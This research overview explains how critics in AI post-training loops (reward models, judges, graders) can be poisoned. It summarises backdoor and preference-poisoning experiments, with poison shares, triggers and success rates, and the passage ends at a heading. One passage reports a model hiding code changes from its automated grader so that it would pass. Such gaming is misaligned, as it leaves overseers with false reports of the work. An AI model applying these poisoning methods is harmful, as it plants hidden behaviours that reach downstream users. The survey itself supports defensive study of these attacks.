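# Poisoned critics in AI self-improvement loops

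## What critics do in self-improvement loops, and how they can be poisoned

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, where it predicts enormous quantities of text. It then learns how to behave in post-training, where developers correct its outputs. Until a few years ago, paid human raters made most of the judgments needed for this correction, but they are slow and expensive, so developers now give much of the work to other models. A *critic* is any model whose scores, rankings or comments are used to improve another model, called the *student* (or the policy, in papers on reinforcement learning). This process often repeats in a *self-improvement loop*, where a model produces outputs, a critic assesses them, and the assessment is used to change the model, its prompt or its successor.

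One kind of critic is a *reward model*, which developers train on *preference data*, pairs of outputs with the better one labeled, to give new outputs a numerical score. Another is a *judge*, a language model instructed to score or compare outputs, usually using a *rubric*, a set of written criteria. A generative reward model combines features of both, writing out its reasoning about an answer before scoring it. "Grader" is a looser term, common where a task has a right answer or a test to pass.

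A *poisoned critic* is one whose feedback serves a hidden aim, either because someone has altered its training data, weights (the numbers that a model learns) or instructions, or because it pursues an aim of its own. The student learns whatever the feedback rewards and has no separate access to what its developers wanted. The practical question is how much of the hidden aim the student can learn before anyone notices.

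Using a model to supply the feedback became well known with Constitutional AI, which Anthropic researchers described in December 2022. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using written principles, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the rewrites. A model then used the same principles to choose between pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on those choices. Anthropic has trained Claude models with versions of this technique since 2023. In January 2026 it wrote that Claude now produces training material for future versions of Claude, including "rankings of possible responses". The loop therefore runs across generations of models as well as within one training run.

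### Four routes from critic to student

In reinforcement learning, the student writes several responses to a prompt, the critic scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Because the critic scores the student's current outputs, a bias in the critic keeps affecting training as the student changes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published post-training recipe, uses reinforcement learning rather than training on a fixed preference dataset so that the reward acts on the student's own outputs. It takes prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but does not train on the dataset's preference labels. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, generates every reward.

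A critic can also label pairs of outputs for later use. Developers may fit a reward model to the labels, or they may use *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the student directly on the labelled pairs without a reward model. A poisoned critic can interfere only while it is labelling, and people can inspect the saved labels afterwards. But developers may train any number of students on the same labels.

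The third route is selection. *Distillation* trains a student on the outputs or probabilities of another model, the teacher, and developers commonly draw several outputs per prompt and keep the ones that a critic scores highest. For the chat data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA sampled several candidate replies from the open model GLM-5 and had its own critic, Nemotron-GenRM, pick the best. Selection cannot introduce a behaviour that the teacher never shows, but it can make a rare one more common. If 1% of the teacher's replies contain some behaviour and the critic always picks such a reply when there is one, then with eight candidates per prompt, 7.7% of the training data will contain it.

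Finally, the critic may write comments, which the student reads before revising its answer. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained critics of 7 to 13 billion parameters to advise students of 7 to 70 billion parameters, without training the students. With an ordinary LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as critic, GPT-4 preferred the revised answer to the first one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. After the critic was trained, the figure was 81%. So a small critic can help students several times its size, at least when its advice is good. The reward for these critics came from another critic, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, which compared the answers before and after revision, so whoever controlled that model could have influenced the comments too.

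### AI feedback in current post-training

AI developers already use models as critics in training. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored the student's responses against reference answers, while a reward model trained on human preferences scored responses that had no reference. *Thomson* (2026) lists judge-based rewards for completeness, style, the model's account of its own identity, and agreement with a written constitution.

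In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the student has about 30 billion parameters. The critic is Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, which has 235 billion. NVIDIA trained it further to compare two answers, giving each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking score from 1 to 6. The student writes 16 answers to every prompt. Comparing all possible pairs would take 120 calls to the critic, so NVIDIA arranges the answers in a ring and compares each with its neighbours, which takes 16 calls. The critic therefore sees each answer twice, once in first position and once in second, which helps to offset any preference for a particular position. This does not offset a preference based on an answer's content, which is the same in both positions.

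Developers then reuse the same critics, or their descendants, to train other students. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a critic built on the same Qwen3-235B model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) trained "a new variant" of the critic behind Nemotron 3 Ultra and used the mean of its scores on separate rubrics as the reward. A flaw in a widely shared critic would reach all of these models, and replacing the student would not remove it.

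Some developers don't use a separate critic, so anything that corrupts the student also corrupts the critic. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that judged its own answers to open-ended questions by taking a vote among several of its judgements. Voting over six judgements raised its average score on RewardBench, a test of judging ability, from 87.0 to 89.6. According to the technical notes *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), its successor also acts as its own generative reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the student write the rubrics for its own training. In *CriticGen* (2026), a single model scores an answer, diagnoses its weaknesses, proposes a change and makes it.

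### Poisoned, biased and fooled critics

A critic can misdirect a student even if nobody has poisoned it. The best-documented case appears in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward that was meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality but unintentionally favored creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers with these words above answers to the same problem without them.

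The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere, although its playful instructions explain part of that difference. The reward was applied only in the Nerdy setting, but during training the habit of mentioning goblins also grew in samples without the Nerdy instructions, by nearly the same relative proportion. Model outputs containing the creature words then entered later fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5, which had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, also showed the habit, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

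Sound critics can also go wrong when they are deceived. Anthropic (2026) reported in October that during some training exercises Claude hid code changes from the automated system grading it, in order to pass. Nobody had tampered with the grader, but Claude's concealment gave it an inaccurate picture of the work.

An undeserved reward reinforces whatever the student did to get it, regardless of what caused the critic's error, but the cause matters for defence. Ordinary bias shows up on ordinary inputs, so an audit like OpenAI's can find it by comparing scores for similar answers. A fooled critic needs better evidence, such as a full record of the changes to the code. A poisoned critic may have been built to pass the audit. Its developers may see normal scores on every validation set because the planted preference appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the *trigger*. Such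 planted behaviour is called a *backdoor*.

### Who could poison a critic

The possible culprits differ mainly in what they can reach.

| Who | What they can touch | What normally stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | Public text that may enter the critic's pretraining data | Preference labels, the rubric, the choice of which pages to collect |
| Annotator | Labels on the pairs they happen to see | Other people's labels, the rubric, the weights |
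| Rubric editor | The judge's criteria and instructions | The judge's weights |
| Supplier of weights | Everything the critic learned before the developer downloaded it | The developer's later training, rubric and prompts |
| Insider | Potentially the data, rubric, weights and the code that turns scores into rewards | Whatever access controls and code review protect |
| Misaligned model | Its own scores and comments, and any data or rubrics it writes for others | Systems to which its developers give it no access |

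The web publisher is the furthest from the target. Anthropic lists public web data among the training sources of its Claude models, and Claude models rank responses for their successors, so a publisher's text could reach a critic. But the publisher controls a minute share of the training text and cannot know how a developer will use it. A page that misleads a judge while it is looking something up is a case of fooling, unless the page later enters the judge's training data. Annotators are much closer to the target, and they don't need a contract. Part of the preference data for the critic in *Nemotron 3 Nano* came from LMArena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of anonymous models and vote. Researchers have shown that poisoned feedback can corrupt a reward model.

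Rubrics are short and easy to change, and someone may be able to change one without access to a model. Human experts could in principle review each new version, but *Thomson* says that expert review "cannot practicably be repeated after every change" to a judge's prompt, rubric, model or settings. It uses an automatic test as a preliminary screen. The test measures how reliably a judge tells answers apart, so a judge with a consistent hidden preference could still score well.

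Suppliers of model weights have more access than any other outsider, and both *Rufus-Air* and *Nemotron 3 Nano* depend on such a supplier. There is no evidence that anyone has poisoned either critic. But when NVIDIA audited its synthetic data, it found that some teacher models occasionally wrote answers that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It removed those answers by filtering for phrases such as "our values". Such filters catch slant only when it shows in the wording, so they would miss subliminal learning, where a trait passes between models through data with no visible connection to it.

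The case in the last row of the table needs no human attacker. A misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not want, could favour outputs that serve those aims whenever developers use it as a critic. This case is the hardest to rule out because it can occur without any altered file or suspicious login.

### How far a constant bias moves the student

Most reinforcement learning on a critic's scores includes a brake. A critic is reliable only on outputs of a familiar kind, so developers subtract a *KL penalty*, which grows as the student moves away from a fixed *reference model*, usually the student as it was when training began. Write q for the student's probabilities over outputs y to some prompt, p_ref for those of the reference model, and r(y) for the critic's score. Training then tries to maximise

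average of r(y) under q − β × KL(q ‖ p_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under q of log(q/p_ref). It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The number β sets the exchange rate between score and distance: a large β keeps the student close to the reference model, and a small one lets it chase the score.

This problem has an exact solution. The best possible student is

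p_new(y) = p_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) takes a few lines. Substituting p_new into the objective turns it into β log Z − β × KL(q ‖ p_new). The first term does not depend on q, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when q equals p_new, so nothing else does as well. *EXACT* (2026), which proves the same result for every β above zero, credits it to Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023. The form itself is much older. As *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) recounts, physicists know it as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists reached it by 2007.

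DPO starts by solving the formula for the score, which gives r(y) = β log(p_new(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z. Two outputs to the same prompt have the same Z, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Developers can therefore fit the student's probabilities directly to labels that mark which output is better, and a false label shifts the same probability ratio as a false score.

The effect of a poisoned critic is easier to see if the formula is read in terms of odds. If one output scores β higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by e, about 2.72. If a behaviour appears in 1% of the student's answers and the critic adds a bonus of half of β whenever it appears, training multiplies its odds of 1 to 99 by e^0.5, about 1.65, which raises its share to about 1.6%. With β at 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, that bonus would be 0.05, small enough to be mistaken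 for noise.

One round has little effect. But suppose the next round uses the new student as both its starting point and its reference model, and the critic's bias stays the same. The odds then grow by the same factor again. The share reaches about 7% after four rounds (a factor of e^2), about 25% after seven, and 60% after ten (a factor of e^5). Ten rounds at this bonus have exactly the same effect as one round at ten times the bonus. The KL penalty limits the change in each round but not the total change over many rounds.

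The share grows in this example mainly because the reference model moves. If developers measured every round against the original model, the share would stay at 1.6% however often they repeated the training, so a fixed reference is one of the easiest defences to apply. It also holds back legitimate improvement, which is why developers move it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* went through two rounds of distillation, and additional teachers for the second round started from the student that the first had produced. Two rounds is far fewer than ten, but successive model generations add more.

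The calculation also assumes that the bias stays constant. It will change if developers retrain the critic on clean data, replace it or rewrite its rubric, and it could grow in a loop where the student becomes the next critic. The calculation further assumes that answers with and without the behaviour would otherwise score equally. If the behaviour makes answers worse and the critic lowers their scores by half of β as a result, the penalty cancels the bonus and the behaviour does not spread. Behaviours that barely lower measured quality, such as a turn of phrase or a faint political lean, are therefore a more urgent concern than those that lower it a lot, such as writing broken code.

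Real training also stops short of the optimum, and it can reinforce only what it samples. If the student shows a behaviour in 1% of its answers, a group of 16 will include it about 15% of the time. But *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses 128 prompts and 2,048 answers per training step, so about 20 answers would show the behaviour, which is enough to learn from. A behaviour the student never produces gains nothing, because training only multiplies the probability it already has.

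The remaining assumption is that there is a penalty. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations of GRPO, the algorithm in several of the reports above, set β to zero, in which case the formula no longer applies. As β shrinks towards zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, and only the size and number of the training steps limit how far the student moves towards that optimum. A bonus of any size could eventually determine which of two otherwise equal answers the student gives.

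### Why small bonuses can count fully in GRPO

In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the student writes a group of answers to one prompt and the critic scores them. The algorithm then calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) explains that this method doesn't need a separate network to estimate how good an average answer would be.

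Dividing by the standard deviation puts all prompts on one scale. It also makes the effect of a bonus depend less on its size than on how much the scores would differ without it. In the table, a poisoned critic adds 0.05 to the score of answer D in two groups. The four answers are equally good in one group and differ widely in the other, where D would have scored 0.40 without the bonus.

| | A | B | C | D (with bonus) |
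|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal answers: score | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Equal answers: advantage | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Unequal answers: score | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Unequal answers: advantage | −1.43 | +0.40 | +1.31 | −0.29 |

Among the unequal answers the bonus moves D's advantage from −0.45 to −0.29, and training still discourages D. Among the equal ones it produces an advantage of +1.73, and a bonus of 0.50 would have produced exactly the same number. Without the bonus that group would have taught the student nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when most answers in a group get the same score, the group's contribution to the update shrinks towards zero. A planted preference fills that silence at full volume. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant to the divisor, which mutes only minute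 differences.)

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that with two answers per group, standardization keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores. In larger groups with a reward for diverse answers, standardization shifted the point at which training settles by up to 0.19, and trained students of 9 billion parameters came within 0.01 of the prediction. So the division changes the outcome of training as well as its speed, and a bonus of half of β in the critic's own units may act like a much larger one.

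Developers can leave out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) treats the handling of the standard deviation as the essential difference between GRPO and these two popular variants. Without the division, a bonus of 0.05 stays 0.05, but it still decides every tie, and ties can be common when a critic uses a coarse scale. In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, when two answers get equal helpfulness scores, the critic's ranking score breaks the tie by adding up to 2.5 points to one answer and subtracting the same amount from the other. A critic could therefore score helpfulness accurately and still steer the student through its rankings of equally good answers.

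## Poisoned preference data that corrupts a reward model

Anyone who supplies preference data can try to poison the reward model trained on it. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) reports the experiment that most later work builds on. Rando and Tramèr studied *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people supply the preference data for the reward model.

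### A dishonest annotator

The attacker in this experiment is an annotator who writes prompts asking for harmful content, adds a secret trigger word to the end of each, and marks the more harmful of the two answers as better. The attacker wants a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains the trigger word. An annotator could do this alone because the person who wrote each prompt in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset used here, also ranked the answers.

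Hiring annotators would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack. They added the trigger and swapped the labels in a random share of the roughly 42,500 pairs in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. They then built reward models of 7 and 13 billion parameters from LLaMA-2 and measured how often each gave the safer of two answers the higher score.

| Poisoned share | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
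|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

Without the trigger, the poisoned reward models were about as accurate as the clean ones, so an ordinary validation set would not reveal the poisoning. With the trigger, 212 poisoned pairs (0.5%) were enough to push the accuracy of both model sizes below chance (50%). Six other triggers, one of them a single character, gave similar results.

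Rando and Tramèr then trained students of 7 and 13 billion parameters with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO, always using a 7-billion-parameter reward model. They gave each student 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. For both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when at least 5% of the pairs were poisoned. That is about 2,100 pairs, ten times as many as it took to corrupt the reward model. Both students kept their normal behaviour on prompts without the trigger.

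Once the backdoor took hold, the students gave harmful answers even on topics that the training prompts had not covered. When Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter students on the same poisoned data without reinforcement learning, the backdoor did not spread to new prompts in this way. So reinforcement learning made the attack harder to carry out but more powerful when it worked.

### Why the student needs more poison than the reward model

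This is partly because poisoning 0.5% of the data does less damage to the reward model than it seems to. Completely reversing the model's preferences would lower its accuracy from 73% to 27%. At 0.5% poison, its accuracy is 42.5%, so it prefers the harmful answer in 57.5% of triggered pairs and the safe one in the rest, which gives the student a weak and inconsistent signal. At 5% poison, the reversal is nearly complete. Rando and Tramèr also found that the reward model misjudged triggered pairs by wider margins as the poisoned share rose. Wider margins pull the student further against the KL penalty.

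But the reward model's accuracy cannot fully explain the student's behaviour, which changes between 4% and 5% poison while the accuracy hardly does. The poisoned share also determines how often the trigger appears in the student's training, because Rando and Tramèr used the same prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning. At 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 contains the trigger. The attacker cannot write or label the student's answers, so the student has to produce a harmful answer to one of these triggered prompts by itself before the reward can reinforce it.

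Further runs at 3% poison support this account. A second pass of reinforcement learning over the data established the backdoor, although it was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%. Concentrating the poison on one topic, murder, also worked at 3%, but the backdoor hardly extended to other topics. Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason for the gap. Human annotators often disagree, and a procedure that tolerates their honest errors may also tolerate some deliberate mislabeling.

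The 5% threshold may not hold in other setups. The answers in the dataset came from older Anthropic models, not from the students being trained, and nobody checked the labels. A developer who used fresh prompts for reinforcement learning would give the attacker less exposure. The students were also crude, and even the clean ones answered some test prompts with "Sorry, what?"

### Poison with plausible labels

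Rando and Tramèr doubted that an annotator could realistically poison 5% of a dataset. Someone who contributes to a public dataset might manage it more easily, and developers often use such datasets to save money. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) considered an attacker who adds preference pairs to a public dataset to make the student praise or criticise a particular company or group. There is no trigger, so the attack should affect the student's responses to every user.

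The attack relies very little on false labels. Baumgärtner and colleagues used another model, PaLM 2, to add mentions of the target to answers that annotators had preferred, then paired each rewritten answer with one that annotators had rejected. The rewritten answer is often the better of the two. This comes close to *clean-label poisoning*, where every label looks correct and the harm comes from the choice of examples. Other pairs contrast a favourable mention of the target with an unfavourable one, and a reviewer could hardly call either label wrong. Looking for mislabelled pairs would therefore catch few of the poisoned pairs.

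The critic was a reward model with 3 billion parameters, and the student had 11 billion. Poisoned pairs made up 1% of the preference data in one dataset and 4.6% in the other, and the attacker also placed some of the rewritten answers in the student's fine-tuning data. In each round of training, the student generated 32 answers to every prompt and then trained on the one the reward model rated highest. Baumgärtner and colleagues ran three rounds for each combination of six targets, two sentiments and two datasets, for a total of 24 attacks.

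An attack counted as successful if the share of prompts whose top-ranked answer mentioned the target with the intended sentiment kept rising and reached at least 10% after the third round. Eighteen attacks met this standard. In ten of the twelve attacks that promoted a target, at least 95% of the top-ranked answers praised it by the end, so a critic about a quarter of the student's size had almost complete control over this behaviour. Criticism was harder to plant, and five attacks ended at 3% or below. The poisoned reward models were as accurate on clean pairs as before, but people would soon notice a student that mentions Coca Cola in nearly every answer.

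These experiments also show that the attack depends on how often the student itself mentions the target. The attack succeeded whenever the student mentioned the target as intended in more than 5.3% of its answers after fine-tuning. If such mentions are spread evenly over the prompts, about 82% of prompts will get at least one in 32 answers at that rate, but only 15% will at a rate of 0.5%. Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can reach only the reward model would probably need a target that the clean student already mentions often.

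Successful attacks also needed a reward model that strongly preferred the poisoned answers. In all but one, the reward model ranked the poisoned answer above the original preferred one at least 82.8% of the time. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned student's answers, few of the chosen answers mentioned the target until most of the student's answers did. They therefore recommend taking the reward model's data and the student's fine-tuning data from separate sources, so that one contaminated dataset cannot both introduce a behaviour and reward it.

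Poisoning can also amplify a behaviour that every answer already shows to some degree, such as length. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to make answers longer, which costs customers more when they pay by the token (a word or piece of a word). They swapped 5% of the harmlessness labels in another public dataset, choosing pairs of answers that a clean reward model scored similarly for safety but that differed greatly in length. They then trained a reward model built on LLaMA-7B with the poisoned data and used it to train a student of the same size with PPO.

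The student's average answer grew 36%, from 63 to 86 tokens. It wrote a longer answer than the clean student on 73% of prompts, compared with 57% when the attacker swapped labels at random among pairs with a longer rejected answer. Random swaps also harmed safety more. An outside classifier flagged 7.4% of the clean student's answers as harmful, compared with 9.9% after the careful attack and 13.7% after the random one. The attacker got more of the intended effect and left less evidence by choosing pairs where a false label mattered little.

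The corrupted reward model gave the longer of two test answers the higher score 50.2% of the time, up from 41.5% for the clean model. The poison only removed a mild preference for short answers, yet the student's answers grew by a third. By contrast, reversing most of the reward model's preferences at 4% was not enough for the jailbreak backdoor. Length varies in every group of answers, so training can act on a slight preference at once, whereas the jailbreak requires answers that a safety-trained student rarely gives.

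Wang and colleagues also made the longer answers depend on a trigger, a common way of starting a question. The poisoned student's answers were longer than the clean student's on 70% of prompts with the trigger and 54% without it. Chance alone would give 50%, so the effect was mostly confined to prompts with the trigger. A reviewer is less likely to notice an ordinary phrase like this than an odd secret word.

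### Poisoning without a separate reward model

With direct preference optimization (DPO), poisoned labels reach the student without passing through a reward model. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to compare 22 students with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. One set of tests poisoned 3% of the HH-RLHF preference data so that a trigger would make the student mention one of four brands or political topics. Attack success was defined as the frequency of such mentions with the trigger minus their frequency in a model trained on clean data.

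Average attack success ranged from less than 1 percentage point for Yi-1.5-9B to 82 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Model size did not reliably predict attack success. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, it rose from 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, then fell to 54 at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger of two models was more resistant. A result from one student is therefore weak evidence about another, even with the same poisoned data.

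Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relation between that share, r, and the frequency f of the planted mentions. For the small model Phi-2 and mentions of Tesla, the fitted line was

log f = 93.94 r − 7.22

Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by e^0.94, or about 2.6. Across the six fitted combinations of model and target, the multiplier ranged from 1.8 to 6.2.

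They take this to mean that even a little poison can change behaviour dramatically, but the equation predicts only a small effect for the smallest amounts. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise Phi-2's mentions of Tesla by a tenth, from a base of roughly 0.07%. The equation does imply that there is no safe threshold, and that the effect grows steeply once the share reaches a few percent. It is only a rough guide, though. One fitted line puts the frequency above 100% at 3% poison, and another gives about 6% where the main tests measured 65%.

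The training algorithm made a modest difference. In a separate test on Llama-2-7B, where the poison lowered the quality of triggered answers, average attack success was 30 points with DPO and 23 with IPO, a variant that Fu and colleagues think resists overfitting better. It was 29 with rDPO, a variant designed to cope with mislabelled data. rDPO may have helped so little because methods of this kind are designed for random errors, while an attacker's errors are all in the same direction.

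Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, planted a jailbreak backdoor in three students of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma). They reported that DPO needed only 0.5% poisoned data, against at least 4% for PPO, a figure they took from Rando and Tramèr's experiment. The 0.5% figure applies only when the attacker first trains a clean copy of the student and poisons the pairs that copy ranks most confidently. With randomly chosen pairs, DPO needed 4–5%, about as much as PPO.

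Selecting which pairs to poison made the students' answers more harmful, as rated by GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, Llama 2 students scored 3.42 when 0.5% of the pairs were selected and poisoned, and 2.26 when the same share was poisoned at random. Poisoning 4% at random gave a score of 3.43. But the attacker needs to know which model the developer will train, because the most influential pairs differ between models. At the 0.5% level, Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of these pairs, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

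Still, some evidence suggests that the algorithms really do differ. Rando and Tramèr also tried choosing the pairs with the largest score differences, and this brought no comparable gain in their PPO pipeline. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two levels of learning make it more robust. A DPO student trains directly on the preference pairs, so the attacker can work out in advance which pairs will change it most. Training also makes the poisoned answer more likely relative to its alternative, even if the student would never have generated it. With PPO, the poison must first change the reward model, and it then affects the student only if the student generates something that the reward model scores highly. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a weaker KL penalty made the DPO students more vulnerable.

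Even when trained with DPO, a model can prefer an answer without giving it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train two students on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned to favor a negative view of AI whenever the topic came up. The students learned to assign a higher probability to the poisoned answer than to its alternative, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts. An answer can become more likely than one particular alternative and still be unlikely compared with everything else the student might write.

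### Poison at several stages of training

The experiments so far mostly test what one attacker can do at one stage of training. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both the student's supervised fine-tuning and the preference training that follows. Their students were Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They measured attack success as the share of harmful questions containing the trigger that the final student answered harmfully, and they judged the answers by hand.

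Corrupting 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data (2%) produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time. Training with clean DPO or clean PPO then brought attack success close to zero. A developer who tested the student at this point would conclude that preference training had removed the backdoor.

The backdoor was dormant, and poisoned preference data could revive it. On the smallest Qwen model, corrupting 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the DPO pairs gave 100% attack success. Poisoning 1.5% of the DPO pairs alone gave 92.8%, and poisoning the refusals alone failed even at 4%. Sanderson and colleagues describe the split attack and the DPO-only attack as having equal budgets, but the refusal set is much smaller than the preference set. The split attack used about 22 refusals and 425 pairs, while the DPO-only attack used roughly 640 pairs, so the advantage of splitting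 is larger than the percentages suggest.

With PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data and poisoning the fine-tuning data each had almost no effect alone, but together they worked on the larger students. This fits the explanation of the gap given above, in which the poisoned fine-tuning supplies harmful answers to the trigger and the poisoned reward model reinforces them instead of training them away.

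The result also casts some doubt on the 5% threshold in Rando and Tramèr's experiment. They included the poisoned data in the student's fine-tuning "out of simplicity", although they add that the attack works without it. Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoning 5% of the reward model's data was not enough on its own, but it is unclear which student they tested. The caption of the relevant figure names the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which, according to the text, resisted even the combined PPO attack. The two papers also used different models and fine-tuning data, so it remains unclear whether 5% is enough without poisoning the student's fine-tuning.

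However, this paper is better evidence than the 0.5% figure for comparing DPO and PPO, because it uses randomly chosen pairs from the same dataset for both algorithms. DPO reached 100% attack success with 2% poison, while PPO stayed near zero at 5% without help from fine-tuning. Removing the reward model seems to make poisoning easier even when the attacker cannot select the pairs, though the same doubt about which student failed applies here.

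The attackers need not cooperate. Sanderson and colleagues also tested two attackers with different triggers, one poisoning fine-tuning and the other preference training. In the DPO pipeline, each trigger made Llama's answers more harmful, and when a prompt contained both, the later-stage poison had the stronger effect. The order of stages can also help the defender. A clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and PPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model did not restore it.

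### Rewards that come from rules

An obvious response to poisoned preferences is to stop using them. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems and programming tasks, and *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) uses the result as the reward. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because they call it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", since a rule scores the answers and training uses no preference labels.

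This argument is about the source of the reward, not GRPO. GRPO works the same way wherever the scores come from, so a learned critic trained on poisoned preferences would pass the poison on to the model it scores. Sanderson and colleagues also assume trusted computers. They note that other researchers have poisoned GRPO in decentralized training, where untrusted participants generate some of the answers.

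Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Backdoors in RLVR* that an attacker can plant a backdoor even when every reward comes from a rule that nobody has tampered with. They added 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science and programming problems (1.5% to 2.5%). They trained student models with 3 to 14 billion parameters using GRPO, sampling eight answers per prompt. A program, not a learned critic, assigned the rewards by comparing each final answer with the correct one.

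Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary math problem with a harmful request, and its instructions lead the student to solve the problem only if it also complies with the request. If the student refuses, it gives no solution and receives no reward, whereas it receives the full reward if it complies and solves the problem correctly. The program checks the mathematics accurately but checks nothing else, so in effect it rewards compliance. Over many updates, the student learns to comply whenever the trigger instructions are present.

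For the mathematics task, attack success rose from 13.9% to 67.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 9.0% to 75.7% on Llama3-8B. On prompts without the trigger, safety scores stayed within a point of those for students trained on clean data. Guo and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of eight sampled answers was harmful, so these rates overstate how often a single answer was harmful. Their average harmfulness score, which better reflects a typical answer, rose from 0.05 to 0.35 on Qwen2.5-7B.

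Little of the effect comes from the trigger's wording alone, although the trigger is a long set of instructions that could itself cause the model to misbehave. Before the poisoned training, adding it raised attack success on the HarmBench test from 23% to 31%. Afterwards, attack success with the same trigger was 64.5%. Guo and colleagues also selected prompts on which other models sometimes complied and sometimes refused. Such prompts produce answers with different rewards, which GRPO needs to learn, and ensure that the behaviour appears often enough to reinforce. The attacker thus avoids the obstacle that protected the students in the RLHF experiments.

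The two papers are compatible because they consider attackers who control different things. Sanderson and colleagues consider someone who corrupts preference labels, which a rule-based reward does not use. Guo and colleagues consider someone who writes training problems, which RLVR needs as much as any other method does. Guo and colleagues' comparison of methods also agrees with the earlier results. When they repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack, with 5% of the preference data poisoned, it was the least effective of the three attacks they tried, while direct fine-tuning needed only about 50 examples to match the RLVR backdoor.

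With 200 poisoned prompts, the RLVR attack worked about equally well on training sets of different sizes, so a developer cannot count on diluting the poison by adding more clean problems. But the prompts are much easier to spot than a swapped label, because they are long and contain an explicitly harmful request, which is out of place among mathematics and programming problems. In RLHF data, by contrast, harmful prompts are expected, because the student needs them to learn when to refuse.

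## A judge with a planted backdoor

Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in a judge as well as in a reward model. *BADJUDGE* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such a backdoor can move a judge's scores. The study did not train a student on those scores, so it does not show what the backdoor would do in a self-improvement loop. Later experiments help to answer that question.

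### Three levels of access

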